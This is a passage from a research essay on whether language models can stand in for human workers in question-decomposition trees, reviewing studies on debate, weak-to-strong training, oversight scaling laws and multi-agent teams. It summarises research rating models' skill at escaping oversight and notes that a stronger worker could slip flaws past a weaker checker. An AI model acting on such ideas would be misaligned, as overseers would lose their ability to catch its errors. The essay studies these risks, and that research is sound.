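*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) openly used models as stand-ins for human judges and had no human group. This allowed the Google DeepMind team to cover nine sets of questions in about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nobody had hidden information, debate made little or no difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without it.

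People might gain more than this. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the small gains were partly due to the models' training, which rewards answering questions directly and seldom involves weighing two sides. Their judges often favoured an answer because of its position. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models prefer text from their own family. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists a similar preference among the known failings of model judges, along with biases towards certain positions and longer answers. The preference for familiar text is a particular problem in a tree where one model does every job, because the judge only sees text that the same model wrote.

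#### When the models already know more

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people in a case without hidden articles. They recruited 507 people through Prolific and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Carro and colleagues then gave the same task to several models that were weaker than the debaters:

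| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Only the changes for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. But part of the human rise from 41% to 58% may be a recovery from an unusually low start, since people in the other versions of the experiment began at 50% to 52%, and 58% is not far above guessing.

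The models were poor substitutes for people unfamiliar with the subject because their answers were already too accurate before the debate. To correct for this, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief about the topic into the model's instructions, true for half of the judges and false for the other half. This lowered average starting accuracy to about 50%, but it also made some judges very resistant to correction. Claude Sonnet 4, when given a false belief, was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Across judges given true and false beliefs, accuracy rose after the debate by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4. An experimenter's conclusion about people would therefore have depended on which model they used.

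Voting also gave different results for humans and models. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with different planted beliefs, showed no significant improvement. An experiment run with models would have missed much of how voting can help a tree of people.

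#### Equally accurate, but on different questions

A model can match people's accuracy without matching their judgments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19 after debates between two copies of GPT-4o. Half of the people held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptical of those views. The people were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when it judged the same claims.

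By this measure GPT-4o looks like an excellent stand-in, but it agreed with the human judges on only 67.9% of the claims. Two judges this accurate would agree on about 58% of them by chance.

The model therefore reproduced only a small part of the pattern in people's right and wrong answers. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between people. But in a tree, the questions a worker gets wrong determine which errors reach the root, so equal accuracy at the nodes doesn't guarantee equal accuracy at the root.

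Rahman and colleagues also gave the model personas, which are instructions to answer as someone with a particular participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, personas raised the model's accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the real participants was 66.1%, no better than without personas. After consultancies, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The higher accuracy is useful to Rahman and colleagues, who want reliable supervisors for AI systems, but the simulated people are too accurate for an experimenter who wants to learn about real people.

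The most dependable finding across these studies is that debate usually helps a judge more than a single adviser does. This holds for people and for most models, provided the debaters are good enough. Whether debate helps compared with no assistance, and by how much, depends far more on who is judging. Experiments with models are therefore more reliable for choosing between two designs for a human tree than for predicting how well either would work.

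### How well do models predict people in general?

Psychologists have compared models with people on a much larger scale. *Can AI replace human subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 experiments from leading social science journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the main effects and 47.0% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one change makes, such as the effect of splitting a question on how well people answer it. In an interaction, the size of that difference depends on something else, such as how hard the question is or how experienced the worker is. Researchers who study trees usually want to know when splitting helps, which is a question about interactions.

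GPT-4 also produced statistically significant results in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had reported no effect. If half of the changes an experimenter tries make a real difference to people, GPT-4 would show a difference in about 76% of those cases and in about 72% of the others, so a significant result with GPT-4 raises the probability of a real difference only from 50% to 51.5%. This calculation is rough, because some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, and trees may differ from psychology experiments. Still, it suggests that a significant result from a model is almost no evidence that people would show any difference.

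The effect sizes were also unreliable. Only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were too large. A likely reason is that a model's answers vary less than those of a few hundred different people, which makes small differences look large and certain.

A model trained on human choices might stand in for people better than one that is only prompted. Marcel Binz and colleagues built such a model, Centaur, by further training the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments (*Nature*, 2025). Centaur predicted the choices of other participants better than existing cognitive models did.

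Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, replied that good predictions don't show that Centaur works as people do. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people manage about seven. This flaw would matter in a tree because limited memory is one reason people need to split questions. A stand-in without that limit could make a node look workable when it would overload a person. Predicting which option someone will choose is also a narrower skill than writing the subquestion they would ask.

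Models come closest to people when grading text. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human graders on 1,994 items using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People agreed with each other at 0.801, and 27 of the models agreed with people about as well. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found the same for some models on debate speeches, although the strong models tended to give lower scores than people. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a model's ability to replace a human judge varies greatly between datasets. A good match on one kind of node is therefore weak evidence that models will match people on another.

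### Would people endorse the steps?

Even if a model-run tree matched the accuracy of a human-run tree, it might still lack what makes HCH attractive, which is that people would endorse every step.

In one arrangement that Kenton and colleagues tested, the consultant could choose which answer to argue for, and it chose the right one on 84% of the questions without hidden articles or images. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. A judge who always agreed would score 84% on these questions without checking anything. A tree can look accurate in the same way if the leaf workers are usually right and the workers above them approve whatever arrives. The trace would then show an approval at every level but give a reviewer no reason for confidence. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong choice in debate, where a second debater argued against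 the one that had chosen its answer.

Asking people directly whether they approve of a model's steps may not tell us much either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses how people can give an answer without having a real attitude behind it. A model's agreement with such answers is meaningless, however high the rate. The paper recommends testing whether judgments change with the way a question is framed. This is a sensible precaution for trees, since Ought's judges tended to believe whatever claim was in front of them. Someone who approves "ignore the outlier" in one wording and "keep the outlier" in another hasn't endorsed either step.

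A model's written steps may also not be the ones that produced its answer. Mistakes planted in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' trees often left the answers unchanged, so a reviewer could endorse every line of such a trace without having reviewed what the model did. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but someone reviewing a human worker can fall back on a lifetime of experience of how people think.

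How much it matters whether a human or a model does the work depends on why we trust HCH. If we trust it because workers follow a manual, a reviewer can check each step against the manual, and it matters less whether Bob or a model took it. But if our trust rests on Bob's good intentions, a model's accuracy is not a substitute for them.

### When nobody can run the human version

Despite these doubts, running the trees with models may be the only way to test them. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours to collect 6,476 human judgments, each a single decision about a short transcript. The six-level tree of 111,111 nodes would need about 17 times as many decisions, or over 17,000 hours at the same rate. That would cover only one run on one question, and testing a different split would require another run.

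Kenton and colleagues could vary the number of rounds, the order of the speakers, the judge's instructions and much else because they used models. If a person spent one minute on each of the study's five million calls, the work would take 83,000 hours, or about 40 working years. Large human trees may therefore never be affordable, and HCH is impossible to run by definition, so anyone who accepts only human evidence about large trees may never have any.

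Human experiments can also be inconclusive. If a small tree of strangers fails at a hard task, the reason may be that they lacked time, practice or a good strategy, and many people who are optimistic about HCH never expected such a tree to succeed. A model-run tree can at least reach the depth where the interesting problems should appear, such as errors that build up over many levels.

This is a good argument for running the experiments, but it doesn't show that models behave like people. If the experimenter wants to know whether a task can be split into small steps, a model-run tree can be enough, because a working split shows that it can, whoever finds it, as long as the model didn't already know the answer. If the question is how much splitting would help hired workers, the psychology results suggest that even a large and statistically significant effect in models may be absent in people.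 Running the model tree at a larger scale won't fix that, because a larger sample only measures the model's behaviour more precisely.

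## Do today's model-run trees predict those of future models?

Experimenters who run trees with today's models often want to know whether splitting a question will still help stronger models, how deep those models' trees should be, and which mistakes will reach the root. Researchers have run such trees since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so the earliest results are now old enough to check against later models.

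### Gains that later models no longer need

EleutherAI, a research collective, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model either answered at once or rewrote the expression one operation at a time, all within a single context. Writing out the steps also gave the model more computation, so EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank spaces to the same length. The padding didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from the written steps.

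A second experiment was closer to a tree. It defined a function f, then a function g that uses f twice, then a function h that uses g twice. In one call, the model listed the values it needed, and in another, it combined them once they came back.

| Depth | Nested sums, direct | Nested sums, step by step | Branching functions, direct | Branching functions, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
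| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting helped in every row. On the nested sums, the gain shrinks with depth when measured in percentage points (51, 35 and 16) but grows when measured as a ratio of the two accuracies (about 4, 9 and 11).

The prompt may also have hurt the tree's performance. One worked example for the combining step gives f(5) as 5, then uses the correct value, 44. If the experiment used that text, the example taught the model to disregard the subanswers it received.

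Splitting problems into steps didn't help GPT-3 on MathQA, a set of word problems with five options each, because even the individual steps were too hard for it. It scored between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without worked solutions, where guessing would score 20%.

Models can now do the easier tasks in a single step. *OrchestraBench* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every small arithmetic problem in its test without splitting any of them. Splitting such problems did raise GPT-3's score by 51 points, but it would have been wrong to predict that future models would need to do the same.

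*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a more practical case, in which researchers at Ought improved question-answering in Elicit, Ought's research assistant. They inspected the trace of each failure and refined the step that caused it. In Elicit's original method, a small model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and a larger model, text-davinci-002, answered from that paragraph. The researchers instead had the larger model assess every paragraph separately, then answer from all those that seemed relevant. Finally, they added worked examples to the answering prompt.

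| Question about a paper | Original method | Every paragraph assessed | With worked examples too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiments did it report? | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 55% | 69% |

In three of the four rows, roughly half of the improvement came from the worked examples, which don't split anything. The original method was already a small decomposition, so the table compares two ways of splitting rather than splitting with no splitting.

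On the placebo task, a model with the paper pasted into its prompt, without splitting the task, identified whether a trial used a placebo 69% of the time and described the placebo correctly 30% of the time. The final tree reached 98% and 65%, though the second figure comes from only 20 papers. One branch of the tree imitated how the researchers themselves read a paper, by listing the groups in the trial and checking whether any looked like a placebo group. The traces showed that this branch contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the gain came from asking the same question of every paragraph. A simple keyword search classified 94% of the trials correctly.

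Reppert and colleagues concluded that most of their splits worked by helping the model use a long text. Newer models have partly overcome their difficulty with long texts. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, many times the length of a research paper. Nobody seems to have rerun the placebo task with a current model, so it is unclear how much of the gain from splitting remains. Reppert and colleagues expected the advantage of supervised steps to be temporary, and wrote that without better tools, training on outcomes would eventually "crush" it.

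### Why the gain can rise before it falls

A small calculation shows how these results fit together. Suppose a question takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and no one corrects mistakes. The tree then succeeds with probability p¹⁰. If a single call succeeds with probability q, the gain from splitting is p¹⁰ − q. With invented values for three models:

| Model | Each step | Tree | Single call | Gain |
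|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 0.6% | 0% | Under 1 point |
| Middling | 95% | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Strong | 99.5% | 95% | 97% | −2 points |

A forecaster would predict from the first two models alone that splitting helps more as models improve, but from the last two alone that it soon becomes useless. GPT-3 resembles the weak model on MathQA and the middling one on nested sums.

There is also evidence for the right-hand side of the curve. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches across several popular applications and found that the advantage of multi-agent systems shrinks as the underlying models improve.

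But the curve is for a ten-step question. On a question that takes 100 steps, the strong model's tree would succeed 61% of the time, and a single call might well fail. If so, the gain has moved to longer questions, and an experimenter who tests every new model on the same questions will miss it.

### Where current models still gain

Current models gain most from splitting when an answer depends on a large amount of text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the text as a variable in a programming session instead of putting it all in the model's context. The root model receives the text's length and opening lines, then writes code that splits the text and calls a model on the pieces. Only a short extract of the code's printed output goes back into the root's context. Like Patchwork's pointers, the variable lets a worker handle text without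 reading it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formalises a similar arrangement, in which each call reads only its own subproblem and returns only an answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared two models, GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder, under three conditions: the model alone, the model with the programming session but no calls to other models, and the full system. GPT-5's helpers were copies of the smaller GPT-5 mini.

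| Task | GPT-5: alone | Session only | With calls | Qwen3-Coder: alone | Session only | With calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Searching 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG: totals over a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

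On the first two tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from the session, which is not decomposition in the sense of giving subquestions to workers. The calls mattered on the two OOLONG tasks, where the answer depends on almost every line. They also helped GPT-5 more than Qwen3-Coder on all four tasks, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

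Letting the helpers call their own helpers widened the gap. With three levels, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder improved on the document search, from 44.7 to 68.7, but fell from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG and from 56.0 to 44.0 on the code questions. Its programs often contained syntax errors, and each extra level added more programs that could fail. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the core experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted replies and much higher token use. Someone who tested only these open models might have concluded that deep trees don't work.

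Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of linked subproblems. It scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. Recursion raised its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%, but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the recursive model's overall score rose to 65.6%, and it beat the model working alone in all five subjects, scoring 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science.

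Splitting the work hurt the model's results at first but improved them once the model had a good way to split, with no change to the model or its tools. The mathematics result without hints would have been a poor guide to later models, which may find a good split on their own.

### One design, several models

The best evidence about future models comes from running one design on models of different strengths. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models this way, from one with half a billion parameters up to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. With smaller questions and no extra training, the smallest model rose from 9% to 86% at selecting an operation and from 0% to 85% on requests that combine several operations. All nine models got the same score at selecting an operation, so on such nodes a weak model's results predict a strong model's almost perfectly.

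The exception was labelling, in which the model names a shape from a description. The researchers found no way to break this task down. The five smaller models scored 67%, 78%, 67%, 78% and 89%, while Opus and Fable scored 100%. All of these are multiples of one ninth, so the test may have had as few as nine items. Even so, performance is similar across models where the split has removed the difficulty, and depends on the model where some difficulty remains.

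Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a larger comparison in which models had to use tools over many steps. They tested nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, with 260 combinations in total. The centralised team is the closest to a decomposition tree, because an orchestrator hands out subtasks and assembles the results. These are the average scores:

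| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |

The single agents did about equally well on the first three benchmarks, yet the team's effect ranged from a loss of seven points to a gain of 28. Task structure explains much of the remaining variation. In financial analysis, separate workers can study regulatory news, company filings and operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three actions in a fixed order. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check an inventory that every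 agent could already see.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless inferred a general rule from their data that teams help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt when it scores above that. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks. But the threshold is imprecise because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, one of which, the effect of adding agents, could plausibly be negative, zero or four times its estimate. Varying that coefficient alone across its confidence interval moves the threshold by almost a standard deviation of the single-agent scores. The other coefficient is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

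Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in a new setting, after registering their plan in advance. Their agents handled simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The team had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The table gives the single agent's score and, in brackets, the change in points when the team took over:

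| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% (+2.7) | 68.0% (−23.3) | 32.7% (−13.3) |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% (−16.7) | 76.0% (−28.0) | 77.3% (−11.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% (−16.0) | 77.3% (−36.0) | 34.0% (−22.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% (−25.3) | 80.0% (−54.7) | 91.3% (−80.7) |

The rule predicted gains in the two cells that are clearly below 45%, but the team lost there by 13 and 22 points. The team was limited to four times the tokens of a fairly heavy single-agent run. Without that limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

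Some of the losses come from a flaw in this particular team. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and only 25% of its orders to change the database ran exactly as written. A repair raised this to 72% in a trial of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the experiment. The team also gained ten points in one cell where it had otherwise tied when a different model played the simulated customer.

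### A slope that appears from nothing

In five of the six comparisons within a model family, the stronger model lost more from working as a team. Part of such a pattern appears even when there is no trend, so these comparisons alone don't establish one.

The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent is lucky in its run, its score goes up and the measured gain goes down by the same amount. Plotting gains against those same scores therefore produces a downward slope. Yang and Shi prove that the slope tends towards

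λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability.

Kim and colleagues' two smallest benchmarks had 20 tasks per cell, so each score had a standard deviation of about ten points, or an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. If the models' real abilities had a standard deviation of 15 points, λ would be 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. The measured gain would then fall by about three points for every ten points of strength, even if splitting helped all models equally.

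The remedy is to measure a model's strength on different tasks from those used to measure the gain. When Yang and Shi did this, the gain fell by an estimated 4.1 points for every ten points of strength. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.1 points to a rise of 6.8, so it is unclear from their data whether stronger models gain less.

### Why stronger models may need different trees

A tree built around today's models may have the wrong shape for later ones. The book-summarising trees of Wu and colleagues needed about 200 leaves for an average book because GPT-3 could read so little at once. GPT-5 could read all of those passages, about 120,000 tokens, at once, so the tree would shrink to a single node. But a model may not use everything it can read. GPT-5 alone scored only 44% on OOLONG, whose texts are 131,000 tokens long and fit easily into its context.

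Stronger models may also need fewer helpers. Kim and colleagues varied team size and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from expanding a centralised team beyond five.

It is less clear how much a better splitter would help. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) tested all nine pairings of three sizes of Qwen2.5, with one model splitting the task and the other carrying it out. Using a larger model helped more for carrying out the task than for splitting it. Kim and colleagues similarly found that teams with strong helpers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak helpers and a strong orchestrator. But a weak splitter may not be an adequate stand-in for a strong one on problems that are hard to split, where the hints for GPT-5.2 made a large difference. Those are the problems for which people want trees.

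As models improve, the kinds of errors they make change as well as the number. At depth three, 46% of GPT-3's answers to the nested sums were malformed, with unbalanced brackets or missing steps, errors that a program can catch. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that a later open model, gpt-oss-20B, solved 92.5% of a set of simple text problems in one call, but when the work was split into a pipeline, the program could read only 65% of its replies. Developers can fix formatting errors, and stronger models make fewer of them, so the remaining errors are more likely to be fluent, well-formatted answers that are wrong.

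Rare errors are also harder to study. If a model errs at 1% of nodes, a reviewer who checks 300 nodes will find about three mistakes. If a later model errs at 0.01%, the same reviewer will probably find none, yet a tree of 111,111 nodes would still contain about 11. The experimenter also can't assume that these mistakes will resemble the earlier model's. Stronger models tend to share more of their mistakes, so the few that remain may be those that voting can't remove.

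*The Decomposition Tax* sensibly measures the harm from splitting a task only when the model can do that task in one call. Ministral-8B, another open model, scored 8.5% on the text problems in one call, so a failure by its pipeline would not have shown whether splitting was to blame. But GPT-3 gained most from splitting on sums that it could not do in one call. Harm and gains therefore tend to come from different tasks, and an estimate of the harm on easy problems doesn't show whether a tree is worthwhile on hard ones.

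### When a weak model plays the person

Some experiments address future models by having a weak model stand in for a person and a stronger one for the future AI. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI set out this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model, using a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the weaker model's. GPT-4 trained this way typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model.

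Burns and colleagues named two ways in which the comparison could be too optimistic. One is imitation saliency: a future model may find human errors easy to predict and copy because it has learned from so much human writing, whereas GPT-4 may find GPT-2's errors odd and hard to copy. This matters wherever a person checks replies from lower in the tree. A strong worker that has learned what people overlook could give replies with flaws the checker would miss, even if GPT-4 never does this to a GPT-2-level checker.

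*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls the other limitation pretraining leakage. GPT-4 was trained on human solutions to the kinds of problems used in the experiments, so the weak teacher mostly has to bring out what the model already learned from people. Nobody has written down solutions to problems beyond human ability. A tree in which weak models direct strong ones through school mathematics may therefore work far better than the same tree would at the frontier of research.

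Both mismatches concern honest mistakes, and honest mistakes by present models are weak evidence about a model that errs on purpose.

### Fitting a curve to oversight

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues went further and tried to predict how well weak systems will oversee stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning. They gave each model a rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill at overseeing and at escaping oversight. They assumed that each skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability, then flattens again once the model has mastered the game.

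They fitted these curves to four games: debate, a social deduction game called Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They then considered a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the predicted chance that the whole chain succeeds was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the war game.

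Choosing the number of oversight steps is like choosing how finely to split a question. Suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points. In one step, the overseer faces a system 400 points stronger and wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points, it wins each step 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, it wins each step 85% of the time but all four only 52% of the time. The best number of steps depends on the overseer's advantage, which the experimenter has to estimate from current models.

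The forecast depends on general ability predicting skill at a particular job well, and the agent studies cast doubt on that. The general intelligence index that Kim and colleagues used correlated at only 0.45 with a model's average score as a single agent on their six benchmarks. In Yang and Shi's telecoms tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, running on a laptop, scored 94.7%, higher than both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

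The straight line is also only an assumption beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested, since a skill that looks flat may start to rise and a rising one may level off. Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. If related overseers tend to fail on the same cases, the chance of getting through every step is higher than the product, but repeating a step after a failure helps less.

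### What is likely to carry over

The structure of a task is the safest thing to extrapolate to future models. Whether a company's filings and the news about it can be studied separately doesn't depend on who studies them, and neither does the order of the steps in building a wall. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of team designs was fairly stable. Their fitted model picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, although it predicted absolute scores poorly on new benchmarks. A future model may do in one step what now takes ten, and the structure would then stop mattering for that task, but it should still matter for longer tasks of the same kind.

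The reasons for extra cost should also persist even as prices change, because isolated workers each need to read instructions and background, and someone has to read their replies. Kim and colleagues' teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than a single agent. In Yang and Shi's later tests, with newer models, the teams typically wrote about three to six times as much as the single agent. Splitting the work can cost less when a text is too long for anyone to read in full. For the 1,000-document search, GPT-5's recursive system cost $0.99 per question on average, while feeding all the documents to the cheaper GPT-5 mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75.

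If every step has to be right, the chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, whatever the model, but today's error rates don't carry over to future models. Summary figures are also less reliable guides than this rule, partly because they depend on how errors are measured. Kim and colleagues report that teams whose members never communicated with each other amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of extra work, based on the tokens in the traces. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent.

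A successful tree is better evidence about the future than a failed one, as Ong pointed out for single tasks. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, stronger models completed most of the small steps that weaker ones did, although this doesn't show that stronger models will need the tree. A tree may fail because of syntax errors, a short context or a poor choice of split. Changing only the split raised GPT-5.2's mathematics score from 5.6% to 32.0%.

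## How can a small human-run sample check a large model-run experiment?

People can't run a tree with 111,111 nodes, but they can run a small part of the same experiment. Comparing their results with the model's shows how well the model substitutes for them. People can take over single nodes, one kind of node, or whole trees for a random sample of the questions.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a looser check that is common in behavioural research, where researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then use it alone in a related one. They cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which tested the model on new scenarios. They argue that such a resemblance is useful for exploring ideas but can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting.

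### Giving a person and a model the same context

The smallest comparison covers a single node. The experimenter takes a context from a stored trace, gives it to several people and to the model, and compares their actions. He et al. did this for labelling by giving GPT-4 and crowd workers the same segments. In a tree, the contexts should come from both model-run and human-run traces, because a model may act like a person when people wrote the subquestions but not when it wrote them itself.

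Counting how often the model matches a person isn't enough, because people don't always match each other. If two people choose the same label 75% of the time, a model that matches a person 75% of the time is as close as another person would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a statistical test on this idea:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
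2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana, and checks for each item whether Ana or the model agrees with more of the other people. A tie counts for both.
3. The model beats Ana if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance, ε.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of them, it may replace a human annotator.

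Suppose the items are 100 steps that workers judge as sound or unsound. Ana and the model tie on 80 steps, the model is closer to the other workers on 8, and Ana is closer on 12. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%. The gap of 4 points is significantly smaller than 15 but not significantly smaller than 10, so the model beats Ana with ε at 0.15 and loses to her with ε at 0.1.

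Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because replacing an expert saves more money.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Success varied even within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape. In the dataset closest to a judging node, experts compared two conversations with chatbots, and no model passed on it with plain instructions.

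The more models and prompts an experimenter tries, the more likely one of them is to pass the test by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of students' answers, trying about 56 combinations of model and prompt per grading criterion. For 90 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination passed, but only 41.87% of the 5,787 attempts passed. An experimenter should therefore choose the combination on one set of contexts and test it on another.

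The test also needs the same people to label every item, but different workers usually handle different nodes in a tree. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, it lets disagreement rise by at most 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

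Passing either test is weaker evidence that a model can stand in for humans in a tree than in a labelling project. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's label. That is good for labelling, but using such a model in Ought's film-review experiment would remove the lone sceptics whose doubts could get a claim rejected. The allowance is also large for a big tree, where a one-point difference in the error rate at each node can decide whether the root's answer is right.

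### Putting people at one kind of node

In a swap, people do one job throughout the tree, such as combining answers, while models do everything else. Replaying stored replies keeps the rest of the tree fixed, so a person at a combining node sees exactly what the model saw. Apart from chance variation, any difference in the root's answer then comes from having people do that job instead of the model.

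Replacing models with people for one job takes little human time when that job occurs at few nodes. For example, a tree with a root, three nodes below it and nine leaves has 13 nodes. If a person needs 15 minutes per node, putting people only at the root takes 25 hours for 100 questions, compared with 325 hours for whole trees. The person at the root can use the models' stored replies unless they also split the question, because models then have to answer the new subquestions.

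Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, provide an example of how much the worker can matter. They had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems, then split the programs into smaller pieces so that faults would be easier to find. People and GPT-4 both tried to repair them:

| Who repaired the programs | Fully correct, original program | Fully correct, split program |
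|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Human non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4, first problem set | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4, second problem set | 6.3% | 12.5% |

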